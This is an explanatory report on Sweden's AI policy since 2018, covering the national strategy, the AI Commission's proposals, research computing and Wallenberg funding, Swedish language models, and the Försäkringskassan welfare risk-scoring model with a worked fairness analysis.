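# Sweden's AI policy since 2018

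## What has the Swedish state decided about AI since 2018, and who carries it out?

Sweden has had a national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) since May 2018, when the government issued the National Approach, a statement of direction without its own budget. A later government appointed an AI Commission, which delivered a Roadmap of 75 proposals in November 2024 and called for urgency. In February 2026, the Government Offices of Sweden published the country's first full AI strategy, *Sweden’s AI Strategy* (2026), with an action plan. A new minority government took office on 4 December 2026 and made its business minister responsible for AI.

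Most of this policy aims to get companies, hospitals, schools and public authorities to use AI, and the state pays for some of the research, computing power and training they need. The rules for AI come mainly from the EU, whose AI Act applies directly in every member state. Swedish ministers have argued in Brussels for simpler rules.

### Small ministries, independent agencies

Swedish ministries are small by international standards. Their staff draft bills, budgets and instructions, while separate agencies carry out policy, from paying benefits to funding research. The constitution bars ministers from telling an agency how to decide an individual case, so the government acts collectively and directs each agency through a standing instruction, yearly directions issued with its funding, and single assignments with a date for reporting back. The regions, which run health care, and the municipalities,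 which run schools and social services, govern themselves and raise their own taxes. The government influences them mostly through legislation, grants and advice.

AI policy therefore looks like a long list of tasks for agencies. Many entries in the Government Offices of Sweden's *Action plan for Sweden’s AI Strategy* begin with "The Government has tasked", followed by the name of an agency. More than 100 agencies, county boards and universities have assignments or reporting duties on data and AI. The government also told 25 agencies to report on how they use AI, how it has changed their working methods and what risks it brings, and they did so in 2025.

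New laws usually begin with an inquiry. The government writes terms of reference and appoints a committee or a single expert, whose report is published in a numbered series called SOU. The responsible ministry sends the report to authorities, companies and associations for comment, then drafts a bill for the Riksdag, the parliament. This takes time. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and that year the government ordered an inquiry into the Swedish laws needed to go with it. The inquiry published its report as SOU 2025:101, and comments were due by 23 February 2026, more than eighteen months after the Act entered into force and with the bill still to come.

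Innovation funding is handled separately by Vinnova, the state's innovation agency. It awards grants to groups of companies, universities and public bodies that apply together, and normally expects them to contribute their own resources. Ministers choose the programme and the sum but not the projects. For 2026, the government told Vinnova to spend at least 570 million Swedish kronor (SEK) within the Advanced Digitalisation programme, which funds industrial AI as well as other digital technology.

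### The National Approach and AI Sweden

In the National Approach the government set the goal that Sweden should lead in making use of AI, for the sake of welfare and competitiveness. It sorted the work under four headings:

- **Education and training:** more AI specialists, some knowledge of AI in other degrees, and courses for people already at work.
- **Research:** strong basic and applied research, with ties to leading groups abroad.
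- **Innovation and use:** pilot projects and test environments, and the spread of AI in firms and public bodies.
- **Framework and infrastructure:** laws, standards and ethical principles, along with data, networks and computing power.

Vinnova had done a preparatory study of AI in Swedish business and society, which it published the same year at the government's request. Its analysts saw potential for large gains in industry and the public sector, and listed a shortage of skills and limited access to data among the obstacles.

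The government attached no money to the National Approach, so carrying it out depended on bodies that already had budgets, chiefly Vinnova, the universities and private foundations. Vinnova used part of its budget to help set up a national centre for applied AI, which opened in 2019 and is now called AI Sweden. The centre is a partnership of companies, universities and public bodies. Vinnova is its main funder, and the partners also contribute. The centre runs joint projects, offers training and gives members shared resources for working with data and models. It also helped build Swedish language models.

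AI Sweden is not a public authority, so it cannot issue binding guidance or spend on the state's behalf. In 2024 it nevertheless published its own proposal for a national AI strategy, a task that elsewhere falls to a ministry. The government's most recent text at the time was from 2018, and it remained official policy for almost eight years, until the 2026 Strategy replaced it.

### The AI Commission's Roadmap

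In December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, the centre-right government of Ulf Kristersson appointed the AI Commission. Its chairman was Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former chief executive of the telecoms company Ericsson and former chairman of the oil company BP. The Commission handed over its Roadmap on 26 November 2024, well before its deadline, and the report was later published in the public series as SOU 2025:12.

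Svanberg's Commission said Sweden was making too little of its good conditions, which included a population that readily takes up new technology, advanced industry and electricity almost free of fossil fuels. It judged that Sweden was losing ground to comparable countries and put much of the blame on weak political leadership. Its proposals covered public access to AI, adult education, research, specialist skills, computing power, energy, data, the public sector, business and security. They would have cost billions of kronor over several years.

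The Commission also wanted a task force under the prime minister to push the work through. The case for one is that different ministries, each with its own agencies, are responsible for research, innovation grants and the digital side of public administration, and no minister can give orders to another. Only the prime minister stands above those divisions. A task force would have left the agencies independent, but it could have decided which of them got an assignment, and when.

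### What became of the proposals

The government began to act on the Roadmap before it had a strategy. In the action plan, the Government Offices of Sweden date most of the measures to 2025 and describe them as "addressing major parts of the AI Commission's proposals". That is hard to check from the plan, which follows the headings of the 2026 Strategy and does not match its measures to the 75 proposals one by one. Six of the larger proposals had the following status when the Strategy appeared.

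| Proposal in the Roadmap | The government's answer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shared AI workshop for public authorities | An assignment and money for two large agencies | Adopted and funded |
| More computing power for researchers and companies | Money towards Sweden's share of Mimer, an EU-backed AI factory | Funded in part |
| Stronger top-level research | Clusters of excellence, with at least SEK 100 million a year planned for AI | Adopted and funded |
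| Easier data sharing between authorities | A bill promised for 2026 | Announced |
| AI tools and basic training for everyone | University courses for professionals, and a role for schools and libraries | Narrowed |
| A task force under the prime minister | Yearly follow-up by two agencies | Absent from the Strategy and the plan |

The AI workshop is the most concrete of these. The government assigned it to the Swedish Tax Agency and Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, which pays benefits such as parental and sickness allowance. The two agencies are to build secure infrastructure on which other public bodies can develop, test and share AI systems, and to run a centre that advises on procurement, law and ethics. The service is needed because small municipalities lack the lawyers and computing power to build a system alone, and because many public systems cannot exchange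 data with one another. The agencies were to lay the foundations in 2026, but the workshop will not be in full operation until 2030. AI is changing so fast that conditions by then may be very different from those the Commission had in mind.

The proposal on AI for everyone shrank the most. The action plan does not give the general public access to advanced AI tools. Seven universities and colleges received money in 2025 to develop short AI courses for professionals, and the 2026 budget made that level of funding permanent. The government also wants schools to teach older pupils about the risks and opportunities of AI, and libraries to spread knowledge of the technology.

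The government asked the Agency for Digital Government (Digg) and the Swedish Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) to support and follow up the Strategy. According to *Sweden’s first comprehensive AI strategy aims for top-10 ranking*, the Ministry of Finance press release that launched the Strategy, they are also to analyse AI developments in Sweden and propose further measures. They can therefore tell the government that it is falling short, but they have no power over the Research Council, Vinnova or the Tax Agency, so they cannot do what the Commission wanted the prime minister's task force to do.

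Some of the action plan's measures also predate it. They include a regional development strategy for 2021–2030, a requirement that the regions plan their supply of skills, which dates from a bill in the 2021/22 session, and a mapping assignment on which the responsible agency had reported in April 2024, seven months before the Roadmap. The government only "intends" to take about a dozen other measures, including a policy on cloud services, a plan for international standards, talks with unions and employers about AI at work, and a forum named Team Sweden AI to strengthen the country's position abroad. The ministry's press release also mentions a national coordinator for Swedish language models, a post that is not in the plan.

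The plan contains no total cost. Its largest sum is Vinnova's SEK 570 million, which is not for AI alone. The SEK 100 million a year for research clusters is for AI. Other amounts are small. The Swedish Agency for the Media, for example, gets SEK 2 million a year until 2028 to help people deal with disinformation. Several more entries record a larger appropriation without giving the amount. It is therefore impossible to add up the plan's spending and compare it with what the Commission asked for.

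On regulation, the government followed its own views more firmly. Kristersson and Erik Slottner, then minister for public administration, wrote in the foreword to the Strategy, "Applying the brake when facing the future has never been a recipe for success." They want new EU legislation on AI to take effect only once the technical standards that companies need are ready, and they say Swedish proposals influenced the simplification package that the European Commission presented in late 2025. At home, the government has set up one council to cut the regulatory burden on companies and another to keep Sweden from going beyond the minimum that EU law requires. It has also increased funding for the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) to develop its regulatory sandbox, where organisations can try out AI in a controlled setting with legal guidance.

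### A place in the top ten

The headline aim of the 2026 Strategy is for Sweden to be among the world's top ten AI nations. The Government Offices of Sweden do not specify an index for measuring this, Sweden's starting position or a target year. The only ranking they cite, which places Sweden second in the world, measures innovation rather than AI.

A country's AI ranking depends heavily on the index used. The Global AI Index, created by the British news company Tortoise Media, combines talent, infrastructure, research, private investment and government policy into one score. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool also compares countries across research, the economy and policy, and lets users change the weights. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, measures only how prepared a government is to use AI in public services. A small country with a well-run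 administration can do well on readiness and still trail far behind on investment or leading models, where the United States and China dominate. Indexes that count totals also favour large countries, whatever the quality of the work. Sweden was outside the top twenty in the 2024 edition of the Global AI Index, so on that measure the aim required a large rise in rank.

The government has other goals that would have to be measured in other ways. It wants Sweden to lead the world in using AI in public administration and to lead Europe in computing capacity, and it wants the Nordic region to become a global leader in AI. Success in public administration might do little to raise Sweden's place in general rankings, which give great weight to companies and research.

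Some of the data needed for a proper test will soon be available. Statistics Sweden has money to expand its survey of how companies use information technology, with more detail on industries where AI may change the work most. Vinnova must publish a yearly account of Sweden's position in strategic technologies, including AI. Digg and PTS review the Strategy every year alongside the government's wider digitalisation strategy, and the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich democracies, will include it in its own follow-up. With these figures, the government could replace the top-ten aim with measurable targets, such as a share of firms using AI or a waiting time for permits.

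### From the Finance Ministry to the business minister

The government continued to issue assignments after the Strategy appeared. In July 2026 it told the National Cyber Security Centre to coordinate work on the security problems that come with new AI models (Regeringskansliet [the Government Offices], *Regeringen agerar för att stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet*, 2026). In October it authorised the Tax Agency to join a European procurement agreement for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres for AI (Regeringskansliet, *Nästa steg i satsningen på europeiska AI-gigafabriker*, 2026).

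By then Sweden had held an election, on 13 September 2026, in which Kristersson's side lost its majority. The opposition parties failed to agree on a government in more than two months of talks, and the Centre Party changed sides. The Riksdag approved Kristersson for another term on 30 November. His new coalition consists of the Moderates, his own party, the Centre Party, the Christian Democrats and the Liberals, and holds 136 of 349 seats, according to Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026).

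The four parties had settled their programme in November. In the text of their agreement, Moderaterna's *En samarbetsregering för tillväxt och välfärd* (2026), they promise "en offensiv agenda för AI" (an ambitious or forward-leaning agenda for AI). The phrase appears under the heading of a stronger economy, alongside tax cuts, simpler rules and a growth target. Growth was also the main theme of the policy declaration Kristersson presented to the Riksdag on 4 December. Neither Xinhua nor the Reuters account, Johnson and Ringstrom's *Sweden’s new government to prioritise long-term growth, prime minister says* (2026), mentions AI among his priorities.

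Cavling (2026) reports in *Nya näringsministern*, an analysis for the business news site Realtid, that business minister Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, leader of the Centre Party, has special responsibility for AI and space. She told him that she considered AI the government's most important issue, on a par with cutting emissions, and that it must influence everything the government does. Regeringskansliet's *Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist* (2026) lists her as business minister and deputy prime minister at the Ministry of Climate and Enterprise, with no mention of AI in her formal title.

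Her appointment returns AI policy to where it started, since the National Approach has a file number from the old Ministry of Enterprise. The 2026 Strategy came from the Ministry of Finance, where Slottner is no longer listed among the ministers. File numbers in the action plan also suggest how much she can control directly. Vinnova's assignments come from her own ministry, but those for the AI workshop and for the follow-up by Digg and PTS come from Finance, and most of the research money comes from Education. Unless the government moves these responsibilities too, she will have to persuade colleagues from other parties before much of the AI policy can change. She has one advantage that Slottner lacked, because she leads a party whose votes the coalition needs.

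Funding is the more immediate problem. The state budget funded the AI workshop, Mimer and the university courses, and the Riksdag was due to vote on the next budget the week after the government took office. The Sweden Democrats, the anti-immigration party whose support the coalition relies on, had said they would vote against it. The bill will fail unless the opposition steps in, Johnson and Ringstrom report, and Kristersson will probably spend the following months seeking support for another.

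## Where do Sweden's AI research, computing power and language models come from?

The Wallenbergs, a family of bankers and industrialists, provide the largest single sums for Swedish AI research and computing through their foundations and the companies in which they own large stakes. The state and the EU share the cost of the public supercomputers, which serve thousands of researchers and, increasingly, small companies. The table converts euro amounts at about SEK 11.5 to the euro, the rate that the AI Commission (2024) used in its Roadmap.

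| What the money pays for | Private | Swedish public | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WASP, a research programme | SEK 4.9 billion from one foundation, plus company contributions | University contributions | None |
| Berzelius, a supercomputer for AI research | SEK 425 million | None towards the purchase | None |
| Sferical One, an industrial supercomputer | More than SEK 1 billion | None | None |
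| Arrhenius, a general research supercomputer | None | About SEK 510 million | Up to about SEK 275 million |
| The AI factory's own computer | None | About SEK 170 million | About SEK 170 million |
| Basic grant for shared academic computing | None | SEK 115 million a year | None |

Adding up the columns would mislead, because the sums cover different periods and the state also funds the universities where the researchers work.

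### WASP

The Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP) started in 2015 and is Sweden's largest single research programme. Its budget is SEK 6.2 billion, of which the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation gives SEK 4.9 billion. WASP funds basic research at five partner universities (Chalmers, KTH, Linköping, Lund and Umeå) and at groups in Örebro, Uppsala and Luleå.

WASP spends most of its funding on people. It aims to recruit 80 leading researchers and to train 600 doctoral students in a graduate school that spans the universities. Students take courses together, and some work for a company while they study. About 60 companies were taking part in January 2023.

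The programme has also helped to produce a Swedish language model, described below, and it funds many smaller projects. One, involving Tommy Löfstedt's group at Umeå, will search Android software for harmful code. WASP's headline targets are for numbers of people, so they cannot show whether the graduates stay in Sweden or how much of the research would have happened without the programme.

A smaller counterpart, WASP-HS, covers the humanities and social sciences. Another family foundation, the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation, pays for most of it. WASP-HS researchers study how AI affects law, work, ethics and public life, and the programme has its own graduate school.

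### The research computers

The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation also paid for the supercomputer Berzelius, which opened at Linköping University in 2021. The foundation donated SEK 300 million for the original project and SEK 125 million for a later upgrade, according to Linköping University (2025). Berzelius started with 60 NVIDIA units, each containing eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. An expansion in 2023 brought the total to 94 units, according to WASP's *Supercomputer Berzelius to be upgraded*. Another 16 units added in June 2025 were so much faster that they doubled the machine's capacity.

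Researchers use Berzelius for materials science, bioinformatics, robotics and machine learning. In 2024 it normally ran at full load around the clock, and the AI Commission found that users could wait several days to use it.

Alvis, at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, was also a Wallenberg gift, according to Digitalisation World's *Chalmers University of Technology selects Lenovo and NVIDIA*. NAISS's *Alvis* lists 884 GPUs of four types, which AI researchers across the country could apply to use. The operators began removing Alvis from national service on 1 July 2026 and planned to remove the last nodes by 31 August. Researchers at Chalmers had some options to keep using the hardware, but others had to move to Arrhenius in Linköping. They also had to rebuild their software, because programs made for Intel and AMD processors do not run on Arrhenius's GPU nodes, according to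 *Alvis data migration* (2026), a guide from C3SE, the Chalmers computing centre.

The National Academic Infrastructure for Supercomputing in Sweden (NAISS) allocates time on these national machines. Linköping University hosts it, and the Swedish Research Council and 13 partners fund it. According to NAISS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it had 8,611 users in 2025, up from 3,327 in 2016. Demand is well above supply. NAISS approved 3,352 computing proposals that year and turned down 505, and it often gave large projects less time than they asked for. A chart in the report shows requests for 82 million core-hours (one processor core working for one hour) and allocations of 49 million. The director's overview says 82 million were delivered, but the breakdown by research field adds up to 49 million, so the lower figure is probably right.

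NAISS's new main machine, Arrhenius, opened on 8 September 2026. It cost an estimated €68.5 million, and the EU pays up to 35 per cent through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers together with member states. Arrhenius ranked 42nd in the world in June (EuroHPC JU, 2026). It has 382 GPU nodes with four chips each, and its GPU performance is about seven times that of the previous best NAISS system, according to NAISS's *Arrhenius*.

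Arrhenius is much more powerful than Alvis, but former Alvis users share it with climate scientists, chemists, physicists and users from the rest of Europe. The Commission warned in 2024 that Arrhenius was not designed for large-scale AI training and that traditional research would need it first. Researchers with Wallenberg support are better placed because they keep their access to Berzelius (NAISS, 2025).

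### The AI factory

The AI factory is meant for users who have had little access to academic machines, especially start-ups and small companies. NAISS runs it with RISE, the state-owned research institute. It opened in April 2025 as Mimer and became Sweden AI Factory on 24 August 2026. By then it had 75 employees and had worked with more than 200 organisations, according to NAISS's *Mimer AI Factory becomes Sweden AI Factory* (2026). It offers free training, technical advice and computing time, with a focus on life sciences, materials, autonomous systems and computer games.

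The EuroHPC JU chose Sweden as a host in December 2024 and opened the tender for the Mimer AI Factory's own supercomputer in May 2025, but signed the contract with the French supplier Bull only in April 2026. The price, including maintenance, is €29.76 million, and the EuroHPC JU and the Swedish Research Council each pay half (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The machine will have 400 GPUs. NAISS and the EuroHPC JU will each allocate half of its capacity (NAISS, *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory*, 2026).

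In late November 2026, Linköping University's *National Academic Infrastructure for Supercomputing in Sweden (NAISS)* still listed the installation date as "later in 2026". Until the machine is running, the factory's staff help users apply for time on other European computers. The staff had secured 300,000 GPU-hours for Swedish projects by the time of NAISS's annual report.

### The industrial supercomputer

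In May 2025, the drug maker AstraZeneca, Ericsson, the defence company Saab, the bank SEB and Wallenberg Investments announced that they would build an AI supercomputer with NVIDIA. Wallenberg foundations are major shareholders in the first four, according to Mukherjee and Solsvik of Reuters. The operating company, Sferical AI, started in Linköping that August.

The machine, Sferical One, has been running since late summer 2026. It has 1,152 GPUs in 16 racks of NVIDIA's GB300 system and cost more than SEK 1 billion, according to *Miljarddator i bruk* (2026), a report by the news agency TT in Dagens PS. It has almost three times as many GPUs as the AI factory's computer, and they are a newer generation.

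AstraZeneca is exploring drug discovery on the shared supercomputer Sferical One, Saab is exploring defence applications and SEB is exploring financial services. The bearings manufacturer SKF has joined as a strategic partner and is interested in predicting when machines need maintenance. All of them can use confidential data, because the computer is in Sweden and the data stay in the country. A small company outside the group has to use the AI factory or rent computing power from a cloud provider. The factory has its own agreement with NVIDIA to help start-ups and small firms, according to Evertiq's *Svenska industrijättar lanserar Sferical One, en gemensam AI-superdator* (2026).

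Foreign companies are also building data centres in Sweden, attracted by cheap fossil-free electricity and a cool climate. The AI Commission cited an SEK 8 billion investment by the American company CoreWeave and its Swedish partner EcoDataCenter in a data centre in Falun. In October 2026 the French cloud company Scaleway announced an AI supercomputer in Sweden, its first outside France, according to KSL's *Scaleway to build AMD-powered AI supercomputer in Sweden*. Swedish customers may be able to rent capacity in such centres, but the owners decide who gets it and at what price.

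### Relying on one family

The best argument for relying on the Wallenbergs is that their money arrives quickly and lasts. The foundation donated the SEK 125 million for Berzelius in June 2024, and the upgraded machine was ready a year later. Sweden has already waited almost two years for the AI factory's computer, though the comparison is a little unfair, since an upgrade is simpler than a new installation and European procurement has more steps. WASP has also been able to plan over more than a decade, while governments set research budgets for a few years at a time. That matters when a university is trying to persuade a professor to move to Sweden.

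However, a private board chooses which fields grow, and voters cannot replace it. A few people also hold several of the central positions. Sara Mazur, who became chair of WASP in 2020, is executive director of the foundation. She also sat on the AI Commission, which advised the state to build on the foundation's investment in Berzelius. Ericsson (2025) announced Anders Ynnerman, who has served as WASP's programme director, as executive chairman of Sferical AI. This is not improper, and a country of ten million has few people with their experience, but the state therefore gets much of its advice on AI research from people with a stake in the current arrangement.

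The state would also struggle to replace the foundation's money. It plans to spend at least SEK 100 million a year on AI in the clusters of excellence. At that minimum, it would need 49 years to match what the foundation is putting into WASP.

### What the Commission asked for

The AI Commission wanted the state to take on more of the computing. It asked for three things:

- **A resource for training AI models:** SEK 300 million at the start, then SEK 25 million a year.
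- **Computers for running finished models:** SEK 200 million at the start, then SEK 25 million a year.
- **The AI factory:** €30 million at the start, then €10 million a year for four years.

Over ten years this comes to about SEK 1.8 billion, the total given in NAISS's *The AI Commission* (2024).

NAISS's budget for 2026 includes SEK 180 million from the Research Council for the AI factory. That is a tenth of the total in a single year, but the Commission wanted the hardware first, and the initial purchases alone would have cost about SEK 845 million, less than the companies spent on Sferical One. The NAISS budget has no separate income for the first two items. Arrhenius does not make up the shortfall, because the Research Council had committed the money for it before the Roadmap appeared.

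The next step is a much larger European project to build AI gigafactories. The Council of the European Union estimates that each would have more than 100,000 advanced chips and cost €3–5 billion. On 30 July 2026, the EuroHPC JU invited consortia to bid to build and run them. It and several member states will buy computing time from the winners, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The Swedish government brought in the Tax Agency the same day, as it announced in Regeringskansliet's *Sverige och EU tar första steg mot AI-gigafabriker* (2026).

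The procurement is worth €10 billion, involves 18 member states and could lead to up to seven gigafactories. Estonia plans to spend up to €20 million, according to ERR News' *Estonia eyes €20 million share of EU's €10 billion AI computing drive*. Bidding was open until 12 November. The joint purchasing agreement lets Sweden buy computing time in the new centres wherever they are, but Sweden would get its own gigafactory only if a winning consortium wanted to build one there.

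### Models for a small language

A language model learns from text, and there is far more English text than Swedish. A model trained mainly on English therefore learns less Swedish and less about Swedish law, agencies and history. It can also cost more to use in Swedish. Models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary designed around English breaks long Swedish compounds into many tokens, each of which takes computing time. An agency that handles medical or tax records may also want a model on its own computers that no foreign supplier can change or withdraw.

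Sweden's best-known language model is GPT-SW3, which AI Sweden developed with RISE and WASP. Its developers trained it on Swedish, the other Scandinavian languages, English and program code. In January 2023 it had 20 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, and researchers planned a version with 175 billion, according to Reuters' *Sweden to upgrade Berzelius supercomputer with Nvidia AI systems* (2023). In late 2024 the Commission put the figure at 40 billion. WASP believes the model would have been impossible without Berzelius. AI Sweden first released it to selected organisations and later let anyone download it, under a licence with some limits on use.

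The National Library's advantage is its collection. Publishers must by law give it copies of what they issue in Sweden, and it holds newspapers, books and broadcasts going back a long way. Its data laboratory, KBLab, has used this material to train models that classify and search Swedish text or transcribe speech. Anyone can download the models, but the library cannot share the copyrighted works used to train them.

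The use of those works is disputed because authors and publishers want to be asked, and paid, before anyone trains AI on their texts. EU copyright law allows libraries and research organisations to copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them for scientific research. Other users have a narrower right, which copyright owners can refuse. The research rule fairly clearly covers the library while it does research, but it is less clear whether the rule still applies when hundreds of authorities use the resulting model in their daily work.

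The government has asked the library to prepare for that wider use and to examine the costs and copyright issues. According to the Government Offices of Sweden, the library delivered an interim report in January 2026, and the final report is due by 1 June. The state has also increased the library's funding for storage and computing, and pays the National Archives to digitise more records that could serve as training material.

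WASP is giving researchers at eight universities up to SEK 30 million for a new large Swedish model, which they will train on Berzelius, according to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *New Initiative Aims to Give Sweden Its Own Large-Scale AI Language Model*. AI Sweden is taking part in OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open models for all the continent's languages. It also leads work on Svea, a prototype assistant that runs on Swedish servers and that more than 120 public bodies helped develop. AI Sweden's *National and European AI Capability on the agenda as EU minister visits* (2026) estimates that Svea saves staff time worth SEK 50 million a year. These separate efforts need coordinating. For instance, someone has to decide whether the library's texts can go into the universities' model. Alongside the 2026 Strategy, the Ministry of Finance promised a national coordinator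 for language models.

All the Swedish models are far less capable than the leading American ones, which write fluent Swedish and can also reason, write software and carry out long tasks. GPT-SW3 was already much smaller than commercial models in 2024, and the gap has widened since. Sweden is unlikely to catch up using the computers described above. It could, however, produce a cheaper model for routine public work that runs on Swedish machines and answers questions about Swedish institutions accurately. It may not have to build that model from scratch. Sferical AI plans to adapt NVIDIA's open Nemotron models to its owners' needs, and public bodies could do the same with an open model and Swedish text.

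### Companies and jobs

Sweden's best-known technology companies mostly apply AI rather than build large general models. Ericsson is looking at specialised models for telecoms on Sferical One, and Spotify uses machine learning to recommend music. Lovable lets people create websites by describing what they want, and *Mimer the Swedish AI Innovation Factory*, from KTH's supercomputing centre PDC, credits it with a world record for start-up growth. Sana made AI assistants and training software for companies until the American software company Workday bought it in 2025. Lovable and Sana both built their products on models from foreign laboratories, which suggests that a Swedish start-up can grow very quickly without a Swedish model, though it then depends on its suppliers' prices and terms.

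Klarna, the Stockholm payments company, has become the standard Swedish example in arguments about AI and jobs. In February 2024 it said that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Many of its agents worked for outside contractors, so the effect was hard to see in Klarna's own staff numbers. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cutting costs had hurt quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, which it said was doing the work of more than 800 agents by late 2025. The unions Unionen and Finansförbundet had won a collective agreement at Klarna a few months before the 2024 announcement, after threatening to strike. Swedish unions have generally accepted AI at work if employers negotiate how it is introduced and staff get retraining.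 These conditions may help people who already have jobs more than those looking for their first one. In March 2026 researchers working with the Labour Market's AI Council called for urgent measures for young people, AI Sweden reported.

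## What happens when Swedish authorities use AI on citizens, and who supervises them?

Swedish authorities were automating decisions about individuals years before the government adopted an AI strategy. Around 2017, Trelleborg, a municipality of about 40,000 people in the far south, became the first to fully automate decisions in its social services, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare*. Its software handled social assistance, a means-tested payment for people who cannot otherwise support themselves.

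The municipality named the software Ernst and introduced it as a digital co-worker. Ernst used robotic process automation, in which a program follows fixed rules and uses existing computer systems as a clerk would. Such a program does not learn from data, so many people would not call it AI, but it raises the same question of who is responsible for a decision. Schlyter (2018), presenting the process for the municipality, listed the steps as gathering information, calculating the benefit, deciding and paying, with a separate step for expenses above the standard amount. Fixed rules suit the standard amount, which depends mainly on household and income, but not the extra expenses, where somebody has to judge what a family needs.

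Trelleborg municipality wanted quick decisions so that its staff could concentrate on getting applicants into work. According to its own account, published by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), people who applied online in 2016 got a decision within one working day.

Outsiders had trouble finding out how the software worked. Simon Vinge of the union Akademikerförbundet SSR asked for information, got no proper answer and complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen in 2019. The journalist Freddi Ramel asked for the source code, was refused and went to court. An administrative court of appeal ruled that the code was a public record. The code explained little about the decisions, but AlgorithmWatch reports that analysis of the code uncovered a leak of personal data about hundreds of people.

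The Administrative Procedure Act has allowed automated decisions since 2018, but the legal basis for them in municipalities was uncertain because the Local Government Act let committees delegate decisions only to people. In 2022 the Riksdag changed the law to let committees delegate to an automated process. The authority must still give reasons for a decision that significantly affects someone, and the person can appeal. Försäkringskassan decides many claims for temporary parental benefit and dental support with no human involvement.

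### How Försäkringskassan chose whom to check

Temporary parental benefit pays parents who stay home from work with a sick child. From 2013, Försäkringskassan used a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past cases, to assign risk scores to people applying for the benefit. A high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

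Amnesty International describes two kinds of investigation. Ordinary caseworkers carry out the first and allow for honest mistakes, while a control department handles suspected crimes. The applicants with the highest scores went to the control department, although the model could not distinguish mistakes from fraud. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that payments could stop during an investigation and that some parents, who did not know an algorithm had picked them, could not cover basic expenses (summarised in Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*).

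The journalists first asked Försäkringskassan for documents in October 2021. It refused almost everything for three years, including the model's code, its input variables and the number of people it had flagged. The Inspectorate for Social Insurance (ISF) had examined the model in 2018 and concluded that it did not treat applicants equally. Försäkringskassan had refused to release the data behind ISF's report, but ISF gave it to the journalists.

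### The 2017 data

The dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and includes the result of each investigation. The model had chosen 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were a random sample. The random sample makes the data useful because it gives an estimate of how often people in each group make mistakes that isn't skewed by the model's choices.

Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions* compares groups in several ways. Three of the measures need explaining:

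- **Demographic parity** asks whether the model selects people from each group at the same rate.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of people with correct claims whom the model flags anyway.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who turn out to have made a mistake.

The table gives each result as a ratio, so 2 means twice as high for the first group as for the second.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
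| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | More than 1.5 | More than 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a university degree | 3.31 | More than 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below and above the median | 2.97 | More than 3 | 1.09 |

The first group in every row fared worse on the first two measures, but only women fared worse on precision. The model's flags were correct more often for people with a foreign background than for people with a Swedish background, and an official could cite that figure as evidence that the model was fair, or even lenient.

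### Why the measures disagree

For example, suppose two groups have 10,000 claimants each. Errors appear in 10 per cent of claims in group A and 20 per cent in group B. A model flags 500 people in A and 1,000 in B, and half of those flagged in each group have made an error.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimants with an error | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Claimants without an error | 9,000 | 8,000 |
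| Flagged | 500 | 1,000 |
| Flagged with an error | 250 | 500 |
| Flagged without an error | 250 | 500 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 2.8% | 6.25% |

Precision is equal, and the model catches a quarter of the errors in both groups. Yet a person in B who has done everything right is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The arithmetic behind this is general:

False positive rate = [error rate ÷ (1 − error rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × share of errors caught

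If two groups of claimants make errors at different rates, an imperfect model cannot give both groups the same precision, the same share of errors caught and the same false positive rate all at once. Someone has to decide which measure matters most. An agency that wants to get the most from its investigators will look at precision, while an honest claimant has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

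This defence works only where error rates differ, and it fails for women. The random checks did not find more mistakes among women than among men, but the model still selected women far more often, and with slightly worse precision. For the other three groups, differences in error rates may explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Lighthouse Reports found that each group made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the mistakes in the random sample.

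The error rates for each group are rough because they come from a sample of only 1,047, and the false positive rates depend on the assumption that the model scored all 977,730 applicants that year. The journalists resampled the data 10,000 times to check that chance did not explain the differences. They could not study combinations of characteristics, such as women with a foreign background, because each characteristic came in a separate file. The data were also seven years old at publication, and Försäkringskassan would not release anything newer.

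### Försäkringskassan's defence

The agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that being selected is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It told Computer Weekly that people entitled to a benefit get it whether or not the system flags them. It also said the model found more errors than random selection, and that banks, insurers and shops work in the same way. It argued that more openness would help people cheat.

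The point about accuracy is reasonable, since random checks would have put more honest parents through an investigation for each error found. The claim that selection does no harm is much weaker, because waiting weeks for money harms a parent even if the investigator eventually approves the payment. Keeping the input variables secret may have made cheating harder, but it is hard to see how a parent could exploit a table of error rates for men and women.

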